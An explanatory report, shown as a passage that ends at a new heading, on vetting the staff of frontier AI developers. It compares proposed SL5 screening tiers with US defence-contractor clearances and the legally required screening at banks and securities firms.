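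The form would also give attackers a new target, because the developer would hold detailed personal histories of its whole workforce, including debts and foreign relatives that a hostile intelligence service could exploit. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. A developer that collects this information has to protect it nearly as well as it protects its model weights, and could lower the risk by asking staff in the lowest tiers for less information.

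Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure areas unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorised people must always be present in these areas, and when two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Outside developers who work on the company's systems also get a sensitivity level, so the scheme covers at least some contractors. An employee whose check is unfinished can have provisional access if other controls compensate for the missing information. If monitoring raises a concern, a team from security, legal and human resources can suspend access, and the concern triggers a new screening.

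### Private vetting and its limits

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance programme. But they write that private vetting is "inherently limited", and the first open question they list is whether it can suffice for SL5.

There are reasons to doubt how well private screening would work. A private investigator cannot search intelligence files to learn whether a referee works for a foreign service. Lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, but a candidate who lies on a company's form mainly risks losing the job. Interviews with referees would do little to expose an agent whom a state has spent years preparing, although they might reveal that an ordinary candidate has mishandled confidential files.

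A developer therefore has two routes. It can vet privately under the SenL framework and accept the gap, or it can seek the government's involvement through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal authority. The second route also depends on officials, who have shown some interest. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 included "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help that agencies could give willing AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests work on both routes: developers outside classified programmes would design their own clearance-like systems, and people would explore whether the law could extend parts of the government's regime to private employers.

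Another weakness of private vetting is that the company evaluates its own work. The SL5 Standard adapts its rules for secure rooms from US intelligence agencies' rules. The company's protected models and secrets replace classified information, its SenL-5 replaces a government clearance, and its chief security officer or a site security manager replaces the official who certifies the room. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification of rooms gives meaningful assurance. The same question applies to vetting people, perhaps more strongly, because an outsider can measure the shielding in a wall but cannot easily tell whether an interviewer pressed a candidate about a gap in employment.

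The timetable is also a practical problem, because the task force wants developers to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. A company could probably interview a few dozen future custodians in that time, but only if it had already written its criteria and hired investigators. It would also have to deal with trusted employees who fail a check they never expected to take. It would be easier to set up the scheme early and run it on a small group, before anyone's job depends on the full version.

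### Research that people carry in their heads

Weight access is a convenient basis for tiers because the weights are stored in files and a computer can log who opens them. Access to research insights is harder to track. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel scale for insights, from ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker. A company must first meet a suitable level for its weights and then add the measures for insights, because weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. The two levels can differ, so a developer that thinks attackers mainly want the weights might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

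The first two insight levels are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification and an insider-threat programme, which the authors think companies could begin to introduce now. For ISL4 and ISL5, they list "government-standard personnel vetting", isolated facilities, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Vetting starts to resemble a security clearance at about the same point on both scales.

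The number of people involved differs. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Even an amateur who cannot break into a server can start a conversation at a conference. Any researcher who understands how the company trains its models is worth approaching, even if she has never had permission to open the weights.

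The SL5 Standard assigns screening tiers according to access to covered models and security infrastructure, but the assets it protects also include research that would help an adversary build comparable models. A scientist who designed the training method but works only on small test models could therefore end up in a low tier. The separate framework document is supposed to deal with unusual cases, and this should be among the first it covers. A developer that writes its own tiers can avoid the problem by considering what the person in each position could reproduce from memory at a competitor, as well as which files they can open.

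Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartments. They would divide information, staff and systems more strictly at each level from ISL2 upwards, so that insights are held in fewer places and fewer people know the whole. When a company removes an engineer's access to model weights, it no longer has to vet her as a custodian of them. When it divides 600 researchers into six projects of 100, by contrast, it still has 600 people who know something valuable, but a spy among them learns only one project's secrets and can't learn the rest without arousing suspicion. Compartments therefore leave the cost of vetting roughly the same but reduce the harm from each vetting mistake.

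Some people have to see work from multiple compartments, because somebody has to decide which techniques go into the next model. They include research leads, executives and the engineers who maintain the shared code. There may be few of them, and a company with a limited budget for interviews should probably interview them before researchers confined to one project.

### The industry brief and the European code

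Neither of the detailed scales binds anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, has published a shorter account of what companies ought to do. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* draws on what member firms have published and on talks with their security experts, so it is a reasonable guide to what they could agree on in public. On insiders, the brief recommends the following:

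- give people the least access that their work requires, and require two or more administrators for critical tasks
- keep permissions and access records up to date
- monitor behaviour for anomalies
- label sensitive information
- train staff to notice insider threats among their colleagues

The brief never mentions background checks, which is odd because it suggests that firms use ISO 27001, whose controls include screening. Members may consider checks too ordinary to mention, or they may have been unable to agree on how deep the checks should go. Either way, a developer could follow the whole section on insiders without deciding whom to vet.

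The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists background checks among its measures against insider threats, in a safety and security chapter that concerns the most capable models. The checks apply to employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage such access. The chapter does not specify how thorough the checks should be or how often to repeat them, and a signatory may use a different measure that achieves the same objective.

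The words "might reasonably obtain" cover administrators who have never opened the weights but could grant themselves permission at any time. This group is close to the one that Anthropic called sophisticated insiders and left outside its ASL-3 commitments.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, and companies that follow the Code can rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that do not sign have to show this in some other way. Background checks are therefore the expected way to meet a legal duty in Europe, although they are not themselves compulsory.

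A company could satisfy the regulator and still be poorly protected. METR (2025) published a template for a developer's safety framework, based mainly on this chapter, and warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A search of criminal records might well count as a background check under the Code, but an infiltrator with a clean record would pass it.

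### A worked example: 3,000 people in five tiers

Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people and adopts tiers like those in the SL5 Standard. The company and all the figures are invented. In this example, a first check takes an investigator 40 hours at SenL-5, 20 hours at SenL-4 and 3 hours at the lower tiers, which don't include interviews.

The company initially gives many people access to the weights. About 300 can read or copy them, including most of the researchers who study trained models, and all 300 go into SenL-5. Another 200 run the systems that guard the weights or control permissions, and they go into SenL-4. Below them are 500 engineers and researchers who know valuable techniques, 900 product and support engineers, and 1,100 people in sales, finance and similar work.

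The company then builds an interface that lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Only 40 people still need direct access. Of the 260 who lose it, 60 maintain the interface and its security, so they move to SenL-4, and the other 200 move to SenL-3.

| Tier | Hours per check | Staff with broad access to weights | Staff with narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-5 | 40 | 300 | 40 |
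| SenL-4 | 20 | 200 | 260 |
| SenL-3 | 3 | 500 | 700 |
| SenL-2 | 3 | 900 | 900 |
| SenL-1 | 3 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Total hours for first checks | | 23,500 | 14,900 |

The work at the two deepest tiers falls from 16,000 hours to 6,800. The number of people there falls less sharply, from 500 to 300, because 60 engineers are needed to run the new interface. A company that forgot to include them would report larger reductions but leave a security gap.

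Repeat checks on custodians change in a similar way. With a 13-month interval, the company has to re-examine about 277 custodians a year under broad access, or more than one every working day, and about 37 under narrow access, or three a month. But the total number of repeat checks barely changes. Even if everyone were on the 18-month interval, 3,000 employees would generate 2,000 checks a year, most of them on people with no access to the weights. If money is short, lengthening the interval for the lowest tier frees more capacity than cutting the number of custodians further.

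The saving depends on researchers using the interface from an ordinary office, which the SL5 Standard would not allow. It places every system with network access to protected models inside a secure area, where only SenL-5 staff may be without an escort. If one custodian could escort five researchers at a time, the 200 researchers who moved to SenL-3 would occupy all 40 custodians whenever they were all at work. The developer would have to clear many of these researchers to SenL-5 or have them work mostly on models that do not need this protection. At SL3 or SL4, where RAND relies on restricted interfaces and has no such escort rule, the developer is much more likely to achieve the saving.

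Some of the two hundred researchers who lost a permission will take it as a sign of distrust. It helps to explain that the company has reclassified positions, and that a custodian who changes jobs will lose access in the same way. An interface good enough that researchers rarely miss the permission helps more.

### Objections to deeper vetting

Companies object most readily that these measures slow them down. If clearance takes two months, a new engineer starts two months late, and compartments keep people from ideas that would have helped them. RAND accepts that SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity" than the levels below it, and the experts it consulted argued most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when companies protect insights than when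 they protect weights, because protecting what people know restricts daily work.

At least one developer has used this cost to justify a lower level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its safety framework, which argues that society could adapt after a theft and automate its cyber defence, so higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. The framework also states that it follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks. This is legitimate, since RAND offered the benchmarks as a starting point for companies to adapt. But it lets a company call itself "generally aligned" with a level, wording the evaluation criticises as vague, without having carried out any particular personnel measure.

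To limit the loss of speed, RAND proposes spending effort on restricted interfaces. The SL5 Task Force instead proposes preparing now and accepting the full slowdown only if a developer decides that its models warrant it. Both approaches are sensible, but they work better for weights than for research, because no interface lets a scientist use an idea without learning it.

The second worry is losing talent. Good researchers can choose between employers, and some will not want to report foreign friends, give notice of their holidays or accept limits on where they may work next. People with family abroad would have the most to report. The frameworks cover this in less detail than speed. Tiers limit the heaviest duties to a minority of staff, although the SL5 Standard would require the long disclosure form even in its lowest tier. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens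 and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible under the privacy laws of California, where several of the developers have their headquarters. These are large gaps for an industry that recruits worldwide. A common standard would at least help with competition, because a researcher who dislikes the checks at one company could not avoid them by joining another, but it would also make each false rejection more harmful to the person rejected.

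The most serious objection to deep vetting is that nobody has shown how much it achieves. RAND's benchmarks rest on expert judgement, and the task force developed its controls in workshops and consultations. Neither group measured how many harmful insiders a 40-hour investigation would catch that a three-hour check would miss. Thiergart and colleagues partly address this by adding other controls, such as two-person authorisation, which they justify in part by the limits of private vetting against sophisticated adversaries. Their design therefore allows for some bad candidates getting through.

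RAND also argues that investment in one kind of defence does not make up for gaps in another. Excellent software security does not stop an agent whom the company has hired and authorised. This is a good reason to do some vetting before granting access to the weights. It is a weaker reason for the deepest vetting, since the extra hours may add little against the agents such vetting is meant to catch. On this evidence, a developer short of resources should first cut the number of people with access to the weights, then decide how thoroughly to investigate those who remain.

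The company could also collect better evidence by having investigators record, for every case at the top two tiers, which fact, if any, changed the decision and whether it came from the form, a database or an interview. If several hundred interviews change almost no decisions, the company has reason to shorten them, though it will not know how many dishonest people did not apply because they expected an interview.

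## How defence contractors' staff are cleared

The disclosure form and tiers in the SL5 Standard are modelled on the US government's process for clearing people for classified information. Many of those people work for private companies that build weapons, satellites and software for the armed forces. The government's continuous vetting system covers about 984,000 people in industry, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for workers with clearances. Their employers and the government share the work of screening them under 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

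### The company needs a clearance first

Suppose a start-up that writes navigation software for drones hires an engineer for a classified project. She can't see classified material until the company has a facility clearance, which is a government finding that the company may have access to such material. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the company cannot apply for this clearance itself, so a government contracting office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement, and wanting better-vetted staff would not qualify.

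The company must also be organised under US law, have a record of lawful conduct, and be free of foreign control or influence serious enough to make access unsafe. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most defence contractors and, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions. According to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, DCSA looks at parent companies and private equity sponsors as well as the applicant. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit documents including its ownership chart, a declaration of foreign interests and a list of key managers.

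The senior manager responsible for the facility, the facility security officer and the head of the insider threat programme each need a clearance. The government can let other influential people, such as a majority shareholder, go without one if the board formally excludes them and affirms that they will have no classified access and cannot adversely affect the company's classified work. A developer could do the same with an investor it cannot vet, although the resolution would achieve little without access controls to enforce it.

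### The questionnaire and the investigation

Under the manual, the employer can request a clearance for the engineer only if it has decided that she needs classified information for a contract. It must keep such requests to a minimum and not use them to build "a cache of cleared employees". It can submit her case before she starts work, but only after she has accepted a written offer.

The employee proves her citizenship with original documents or certified copies, gives fingerprints, and fills in the SF 86 questionnaire. The facility security officer may check that the form is complete but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. She can therefore tell the government about an old debt or a drinking problem without her manager learning of it from the form. An AI developer that ran the whole process itself would read all of her answers.

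Mistakes on the form cause delays. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency body that leads vetting reform, gives a rejection rate of 2.9% for April to June 2026. Rejected cases took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. The government has also begun to replace the SF 86 with a simpler questionnaire, but collected only slightly more than 300 of the new forms that quarter.

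The depth of an investigation depends on the level of access. The manual sets one tier of investigation for Confidential and Secret information and another for Top Secret and SCI. Both use automated record checks where possible. A Secret investigation may need little more if nothing in the records needs follow-up, while a Top Secret investigation normally includes interviews with the engineer and people who know her. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, an article by a former CIA official in Homeland Security Newswire, says that investigators may examine an applicant's jobs, finances, travel, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal conduct. They may also interview employers, neighbours, friends and relatives. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which a later section covers.

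### The 13 guidelines and the right of appeal

Adjudicators then decide the case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which sets common criteria for everyone who needs a clearance. The Department of Energy records that it took effect on 8 June 2017 and replaced guidelines first issued in 1997. Compass Rose Legal Group, a law firm, lists its 13 subjects:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, and foreign preference
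- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, and criminal conduct
- finances
- alcohol, drugs, and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology, and outside activities

Each guideline sets out facts that could disqualify someone and facts that could mitigate the concern, and no formula combines them. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes a "whole-person concept", under which adjudicators weigh all available, reliable information about someone, past and present, favourable and unfavourable. A recruitment site's blog post, *The Whole-Person Concept*, quotes SEAD 4 as calling the result "an overall common sense judgment".

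Suppose our engineer, like the candidate in the first section, went bankrupt eight years ago and has a brother who works for a foreign ministry. The bankruptcy falls under finances and will count for less if she lost her job through no fault of her own and has paid her bills since. Her brother falls under foreign influence, and the adjudicator will consider which country he works for and how close they are. Concern about the bankruptcy also fades with time, but concern about her brother mostly doesn't, because they are still related.

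Under SEAD 4, agencies must also resolve any doubt about an applicant in favour of national security, as they had to under the older guidelines that still appear in the eCFR. The government thus rejects more suitable applicants to avoid clearing unsuitable ones. A developer that adopts the guidelines would be making the same trade-off, and should decide whether it wants to do so for every role or only for people who can copy model weights.

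An appeal gives some protection against mistakes. If an adjudicator finds an unacceptable risk, the *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, require the agency to arrange whatever due process, appeal or other redress applies. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals handles disputed cases for contractors' staff. The engineer can see the written reasons, answer them, and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. She might show that a debt in her file belongs to someone with a similar name.

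After a favourable decision, she may read information at her level only if she has signed a non-disclosure agreement in front of a witness and needs that information for her work. Continuous vetting, which a later section covers, applies for as long as she keeps the clearance.

### If the engineer is not a citizen

Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The manual allows an exception, called a limited access authorisation, in "rare circumstances". The person must have unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, and there must be no readily available citizen who has a clearance or could get one. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve the exception.

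Even then, she cannot see Top Secret material, intelligence information, or anything the government has not approved for release to her country. She also cannot get temporary access while she waits. An AI developer could use the exception for an occasional specialist on a classified contract, but hardly for a large group of foreign researchers. If it applied the citizenship rule to its unclassified work, it would lose many of those researchers and could face discrimination claims.

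### Waiting times, backlog and cost

Contractors' staff wait more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs reports these averages, in days, which DCSA gave an industry committee after the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June):

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The adjudicators take longer than the investigators at both levels. A developer planning its own scheme therefore needs enough people to read the results and make a decision, as well as people to conduct the interviews.

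These figures cover all cases, whereas those for October to December 2025 covered only the fastest 90%, so comparing the two cannot show whether the process slowed down. The earlier totals were lower, at 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

Investigations have become faster. By the older measure, the average for Top Secret and other high-risk cases fell from 157 days (July–September 2025) to 67 days (April–June 2026), according to the Performance Accountability Council. The whole process, for contractors and government staff together, took 148 days for high-risk cases in January–March 2026, down from 220 days in July–September 2025 but still above the 75-day target.

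All these numbers may be inaccurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another recruitment-site article. A third of the data was off by more than 20%.

DCSA's backlog fell from about 259,000 pending cases in late 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 in the following quarter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for that quarter and does not explain the difference. The council attributes the rise to new requests and to alerts from continuous vetting that need investigation. These alerts matter to anyone designing a monitoring scheme, because the same investigators may have to handle both alerts and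 new hires.

Many people start work before their vetting ends. About 80% of the people the government vets can start after a preliminary decision, but that figure includes many who need no clearance and is based on data from only about half of agencies. A contractor's employee can get temporary access to classified information, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up.

Temporary access can continue past its deadline if nobody enforces it. Homeland Security Newswire relays a report that a White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. She may have had an interim clearance, meant to last up to six months, and has since received a full one. A developer that gives new staff provisional access should make it expire automatically.

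The government pays for contractors' investigations, so the employer's main cost is the delay. A hypothetical engineer who costs $200,000 a year and has no other work for 243 days would cost about $133,000 before she started the classified work, though most companies would find her something else to do. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, estimates that contractors spend around $400,000 a year on delays, according to Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told*. This is presumably an average per company, since it would be very low as a total for the whole industry.

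The council's reports do not include a denial rate, so a developer cannot use them to judge whether rejecting, say, 5% of its own candidates is strict or lenient. Even a published rate could mislead, because people who expect a refusal may never apply, and others withdraw before a decision.

### The company's continuing duties

RAND asks for an insider threat program from SL3 upwards but doesn't specify what it should contain. The contractor rule is more specific and requires the company to "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that could indicate an insider threat. Integrating the information matters because human resources may know that an employee is angry about a demotion, while the computer security team knows that he has begun downloading files at night. Neither fact proves much by itself, so someone should see them together.

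A named senior official must run the programme. That person must be an employee and a US citizen with a clearance. The company's senior management official appoints them in writing and cannot delegate overall accountability for the facility. This makes it harder for executives to blame the security team for a programme that the executives did not fund.

Everyone with a clearance gets initial security training, refresher briefings, and a final debriefing. The company must also track employees who break security rules, so that it can recognise patterns, and must apply a graduated scale of penalties. An engineer might get a warning the first time she leaves a document on a desk and could be dismissed for a third such lapse.

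Contractors must report "adverse information" about cleared employees to the government. This means anything that reflects badly on a person's integrity or character, or suggests that they may not protect classified information. Serious debts or repeated drunkenness could qualify. The duty continues after the employee leaves, so a company cannot quietly pass a problem on to the next employer. Companies may not report rumour or innuendo. They must separately tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage.

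Such a broad duty gives an employee a reason to hide a gambling problem if she thinks admitting it will end her career, and a hidden problem gives a recruiter more leverage. The rule does less to reassure employees than to protect companies, which get some legal cover for their reports. Courts have held that a contractor may not be liable for defamation when the government requires the report.

The company inspects its own programme at least once a year, and the senior official certifies the result to the government. Government inspectors also visit, sometimes without warning. The SL5 Standard, by contrast, relies largely on developers to certify themselves, so a developer would need an outside inspector to make its claims as credible.

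### Criticism and the government's reply

Critics have complained about delays for years. GAO placed personnel vetting on its High-Risk List in 2018 and testified in 2026 that initial Top Secret clearances had taken longer and longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. Delays harm productivity, and they also harm security by putting pressure on managers to grant interim access.

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, lawmakers pressed for a permanent head of DCSA, while the agency pointed to its smaller backlog, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis* (2026). The government appointed a permanent director in May. DCSA has since promised to route cases by risk, give adjudicators better software, and make virtual interviews the default. It is also using AI, which an official quoted in DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026)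 describes as making "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Some individual checks may take only hours, but contractors' staff were still waiting months for a clearance in spring 2026.

The more serious complaint is that clearances have failed to stop spies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held clearances during years of spying for Moscow. Both began spying after they had joined, so their cases are weak evidence against the initial investigation, but they show that an old clearance is little evidence of present loyalty. The government's main answer is continuous vetting, which has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations. The Performance Accountability Council itself rates progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

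The council judges that progress partly by how many people it has enrolled. It does not publish how often a cleared person proves disloyal, or how often adjudicators refuse someone trustworthy. A developer that defends its vetting by comparing it to a security clearance is therefore relying more on the clearance system's reputation than on measured results.

### What a developer could copy

Some of the process needs only good management, while other parts depend on powers that no employer has.

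| Part of the process | What a developer could do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Grading jobs by risk | Grade each position before choosing who fills it, and record why | Little |
| Questionnaire | Ask many of the same questions, within employment law | Criminal penalties for false answers to the government |
| Record checks | Use public records, and other records that the law opens to employers | Intelligence files and restricted police records |
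| Written criteria | List disqualifying and mitigating facts for each concern | Freedom to use all 13 guidelines, since employment law restricts some subjects |
| Appeal | Give written reasons and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision | A judge from outside the company |
| Reporting concerns | Require staff to report, and give one official the whole picture | The legal cover that contractors have for reports the government requires |

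Penalties and intelligence records matter most against an infiltrator. HonestMOS's *Security Clearance Adjudicative Guidelines* notes that 18 U.S.C. 1001, the law behind the SF 86 penalty, punishes the false statement itself. A lie can therefore support a prosecution even if nobody can prove espionage. A professional spy may accept that risk, but an ordinary applicant who wants to hide a foreign business interest will probably fear prison more than losing a job.

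The contractor system also leaves the decision to a government adjudicator who, unlike the engineer's manager, has no project that needs her to start work. A developer could recreate some of this separation by having an outside firm hold the questionnaires and make the recommendation, with the company seeing only the result and any restrictions. This would also keep some sensitive personal information out of the developer's systems, though the outside firm would then become a target.

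A developer that won a classified contract would still face these limits. Staff who needed classified information for that contract could be cleared, but staff responsible for the developer's commercial model weights would not qualify just because the weights are valuable. The government would have to classify the relevant work or create a new basis for vetting these staff.

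## Screening required by law in banks and securities firms

Congress already requires some private companies to screen staff who never see classified information. A bank may not employ people with certain convictions for dishonesty unless a federal agency agrees, and a brokerage must fingerprint most of its staff. These requirements apply to a company and its competitors alike, whether or not they think the checks are worthwhile. These laws are probably the closest existing model for a law on vetting at AI developers.

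### Which convictions bar a person from banking

Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, applies to people convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering. They may not work for an insured bank, own or control one, or take part in its affairs without written consent from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. A bank that lets them do so without that consent also breaks the law.

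The bar extends to pretrial diversion, in which prosecutors suspend or drop charges if the accused agrees to conditions such as repaying the money or doing community service. A teller who took cash and repaid it under such an agreement has no conviction, but she still needs consent. Acquittals and arrests alone do not count. A pardoned offence does count, because a pardon typically cancels the punishment but leaves the finding of guilt in place.

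Anyone who knowingly violates section 19 faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, up to five years in prison, or both. Before 1989, the maximum fine was $100 a day, and only the bank paid it. The current penalty gives managers who approve a hire a personal reason to make sure the bank has screened the applicant.

The FDIC's current rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), requires each bank to make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into an applicant's history but lets the bank choose the method. The bank may offer someone a job before finishing the check, but the person may not start work until the bank has established that the bar does not apply. This is stricter than the clearance system, in which people often receive temporary access while an investigation continues.

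Foreign convictions count too. One commenter objected that banks would struggle to investigate crimes abroad. The FDIC kept the requirement but allowed a bank to record that a country forbids such checks. This may be tolerable for a bank that occasionally hires from abroad, but an AI developer that recruits worldwide could have many files recording only that it could not check for foreign convictions.

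Independent contractors usually fall outside section 19 unless they influence or control the bank's management or affairs. An AI law that copied this definition would not cover an outside technician who maintains the servers holding the model weights.

### How FDIC consent works

Either the person or the bank can apply for consent, normally at an FDIC regional office. The FDIC relies mainly on the applicant's FBI record and must show it to the applicant, who can then ask the FBI to correct mistakes. The FDIC considers the person's age at the time of the conviction or diversion agreement, the time since then, their employment history, how the offence relates to the job, and whether the bank can supervise them. The burden of proof is on the applicant. If the FDIC refuses, it must explain why in writing, and the applicant has 60 days to request a hearing.

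When a bank has sponsored an employee's application for consent, she can usually change jobs within that bank, but she needs new consent if her security duties change significantly, for example if she is promoted to officer. She must apply again if she moves to another bank. AI developers could use a similar rule to guard against privilege creep, since they would have to reassess employees when their access changes.

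For certain financial crimes, including bank fraud and money laundering, the FDIC must wait ten years before it can give consent. During that time, only the sentencing court can make an exception, and only if the FDIC requests one.

Formal refusals are very rare. According to the FDIC's report to Congress, *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), the agency acted on 345 substantially complete applications in the five years before Congress changed the law in December 2022. It approved 276 (80%) and denied none. The other 69 applicants withdrew or got their applications back, some because they did not need consent and others because they expected a denial. The absence of denials therefore makes the FDIC look more lenient than it was. Even so, the law was mostly stopping people whom the FDIC considered fit to work in a bank once it had reviewed them.

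The figures also leave out people who never applied. Between 2021 and 2023 the FDIC received 115 applications from individuals. It insured more than 4,500 institutions but received only 16 applications from banks, probably because most banks found it easier to hire someone else.

### Why Congress narrowed the bar

In *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2022), the House Committee on Financial Services objected that the law made no distinction between a bank president and a custodian, and that the agencies' own reforms had not dealt with the age of the offence. The committee also pointed to racial discrimination in criminal justice, which a rule based on convictions carries over into hiring. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2022), Representative García of Illinois gave the example of a highly qualified applicant with minor drug offences from 30 years earlier, whom a bank could hire only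 after a cumbersome waiver request.

Banks wanted the change as well. JPMorgan Chase and the Bank Policy Institute supported the bill alongside Public Citizen, a consumer group. The House passed it by 329 votes to 88, according to the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *House passes Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2022), and it became law that December as part of a defence bill. Section 19 no longer applies to:

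- an offence committed at least seven years ago, or one for which the person left prison at least five years ago
- an offence committed at 21 or younger, once 30 months have passed since sentencing
- convictions that a court has sealed, expunged or dismissed, if the purpose was to clear the person's record
- shoplifting, fare evasion, use of a fake ID and similar offences, after one year
- offences involving drug possession, which the FDIC takes to include possession with intent to distribute

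The time limits do not apply to people convicted of the listed financial crimes. As the FDIC acknowledges, they can also make someone who got probation wait longer than someone who went to prison for the same crime. If two people commit the same fraud in January 2020, one who gets probation becomes eligible in January 2027, while one whose prison sentence ends in June 2021 becomes eligible in June 2026, seven months earlier.

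Representative Beatty, who led the bill in the House, said research shows that after seven years, people convicted of a felony are no more likely than anyone else to commit a crime. She did not name the research, and how long the risk takes to fall that far probably depends on the crime and the person's age. Still, a lifetime bar needs some evidence that the risk lasts that long, and nobody in the debate offered any.

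Of the 12 substantially complete applications that were pending when the law changed or that arrived later, the FDIC returned ten because the new exceptions meant the applicants no longer needed consent. One applicant withdrew when the regional office was about to recommend denial, and one obtained approval.

In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, Chopra more broadly criticized regulators for banning low-level staff for life while fining large banks, usually a small fraction of their annual profits, for repeated violations. A statute on AI insiders could repeat this mistake by treating a technician's old conviction more harshly than a company's failure to protect its model weights.

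Congress narrowed the bar according to the age and type of offence, but not the job. A custodian and a bank president with the same recent conviction both still need the FDIC's consent, although the FDIC will consider their duties. The securities rules are closer to what an AI developer would need because screening under them depends on what a person can access.

### Fingerprints and disqualification at securities firms

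Section 17(f)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires brokers, dealers, and the companies that settle trades or keep shareholder records to have their staff fingerprinted. The details are in Rule 17f-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reproduced in eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*. The duty covers partners, directors, officers and employees. A brokerage can exempt someone who meets three conditions:

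- the person does not sell securities
- the person has no regular access to securities, money or the original records of them
- the person does not directly supervise anyone who sells securities or has such access

A firm that exempts staff from fingerprinting must keep a written notice that lists the exempt positions, their duties, and the security measures that keep those staff away from securities and money. The SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 17f-2(e)* says regulators use the notice to check whether exemptions are justified. An AI developer's version would list the jobs without access to model weights and explain what prevents people in those jobs from getting it. An inspector could then test that explanation, which is easier than judging whether a company has assessed someone's character correctly.

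The SEC first granted some of the exemptions case by case and later wrote them into the rule, according to FINRA's *Notice To Members 83-3*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates brokerages under the SEC's supervision.

Even large firms can fail to screen everyone the rules cover. *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures* describes a firm whose procedures did not require fingerprinting or screening for some staff employed by its affiliates outside the United States and Canada. These staff did not need to register with FINRA, but they were connected closely enough with the brokerage for the rules to apply. A developer with foreign offices and many subsidiaries could easily make the same mistake.

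People who sell securities or supervise those who do generally have to register, which involves a longer check. The applicant completes Form U4, which asks for ten years of employment history and five years of addresses. It also asks about criminal charges, regulatory penalties, customer complaints and recent bankruptcies. After being hired, the applicant must report any changes to these answers, usually within 30 days.

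Under FINRA Rule 3110(e), a firm must investigate an applicant's character, business reputation, qualifications and experience before applying to register them. It must also have procedures to verify the information in the registration form within 30 days of filing it, including a search of public records. If the applicant has worked in the industry before, the firm must review their Form U5, on which the last employer gave its reason for the departure.

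Some findings lead to statutory disqualification, a bar that follows by law from a conviction or regulatory order. Any felony conviction, even one unrelated to money, disqualifies a person for ten years, as do certain misdemeanour convictions, such as those for theft and fraud. An order barring someone from the industry also disqualifies them, as do some court injunctions. A firm that still wants to employ the person must apply to FINRA, usually with a plan for supervising them. If FINRA refuses, the SEC can review the decision.

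### What a legal mandate gives the employer

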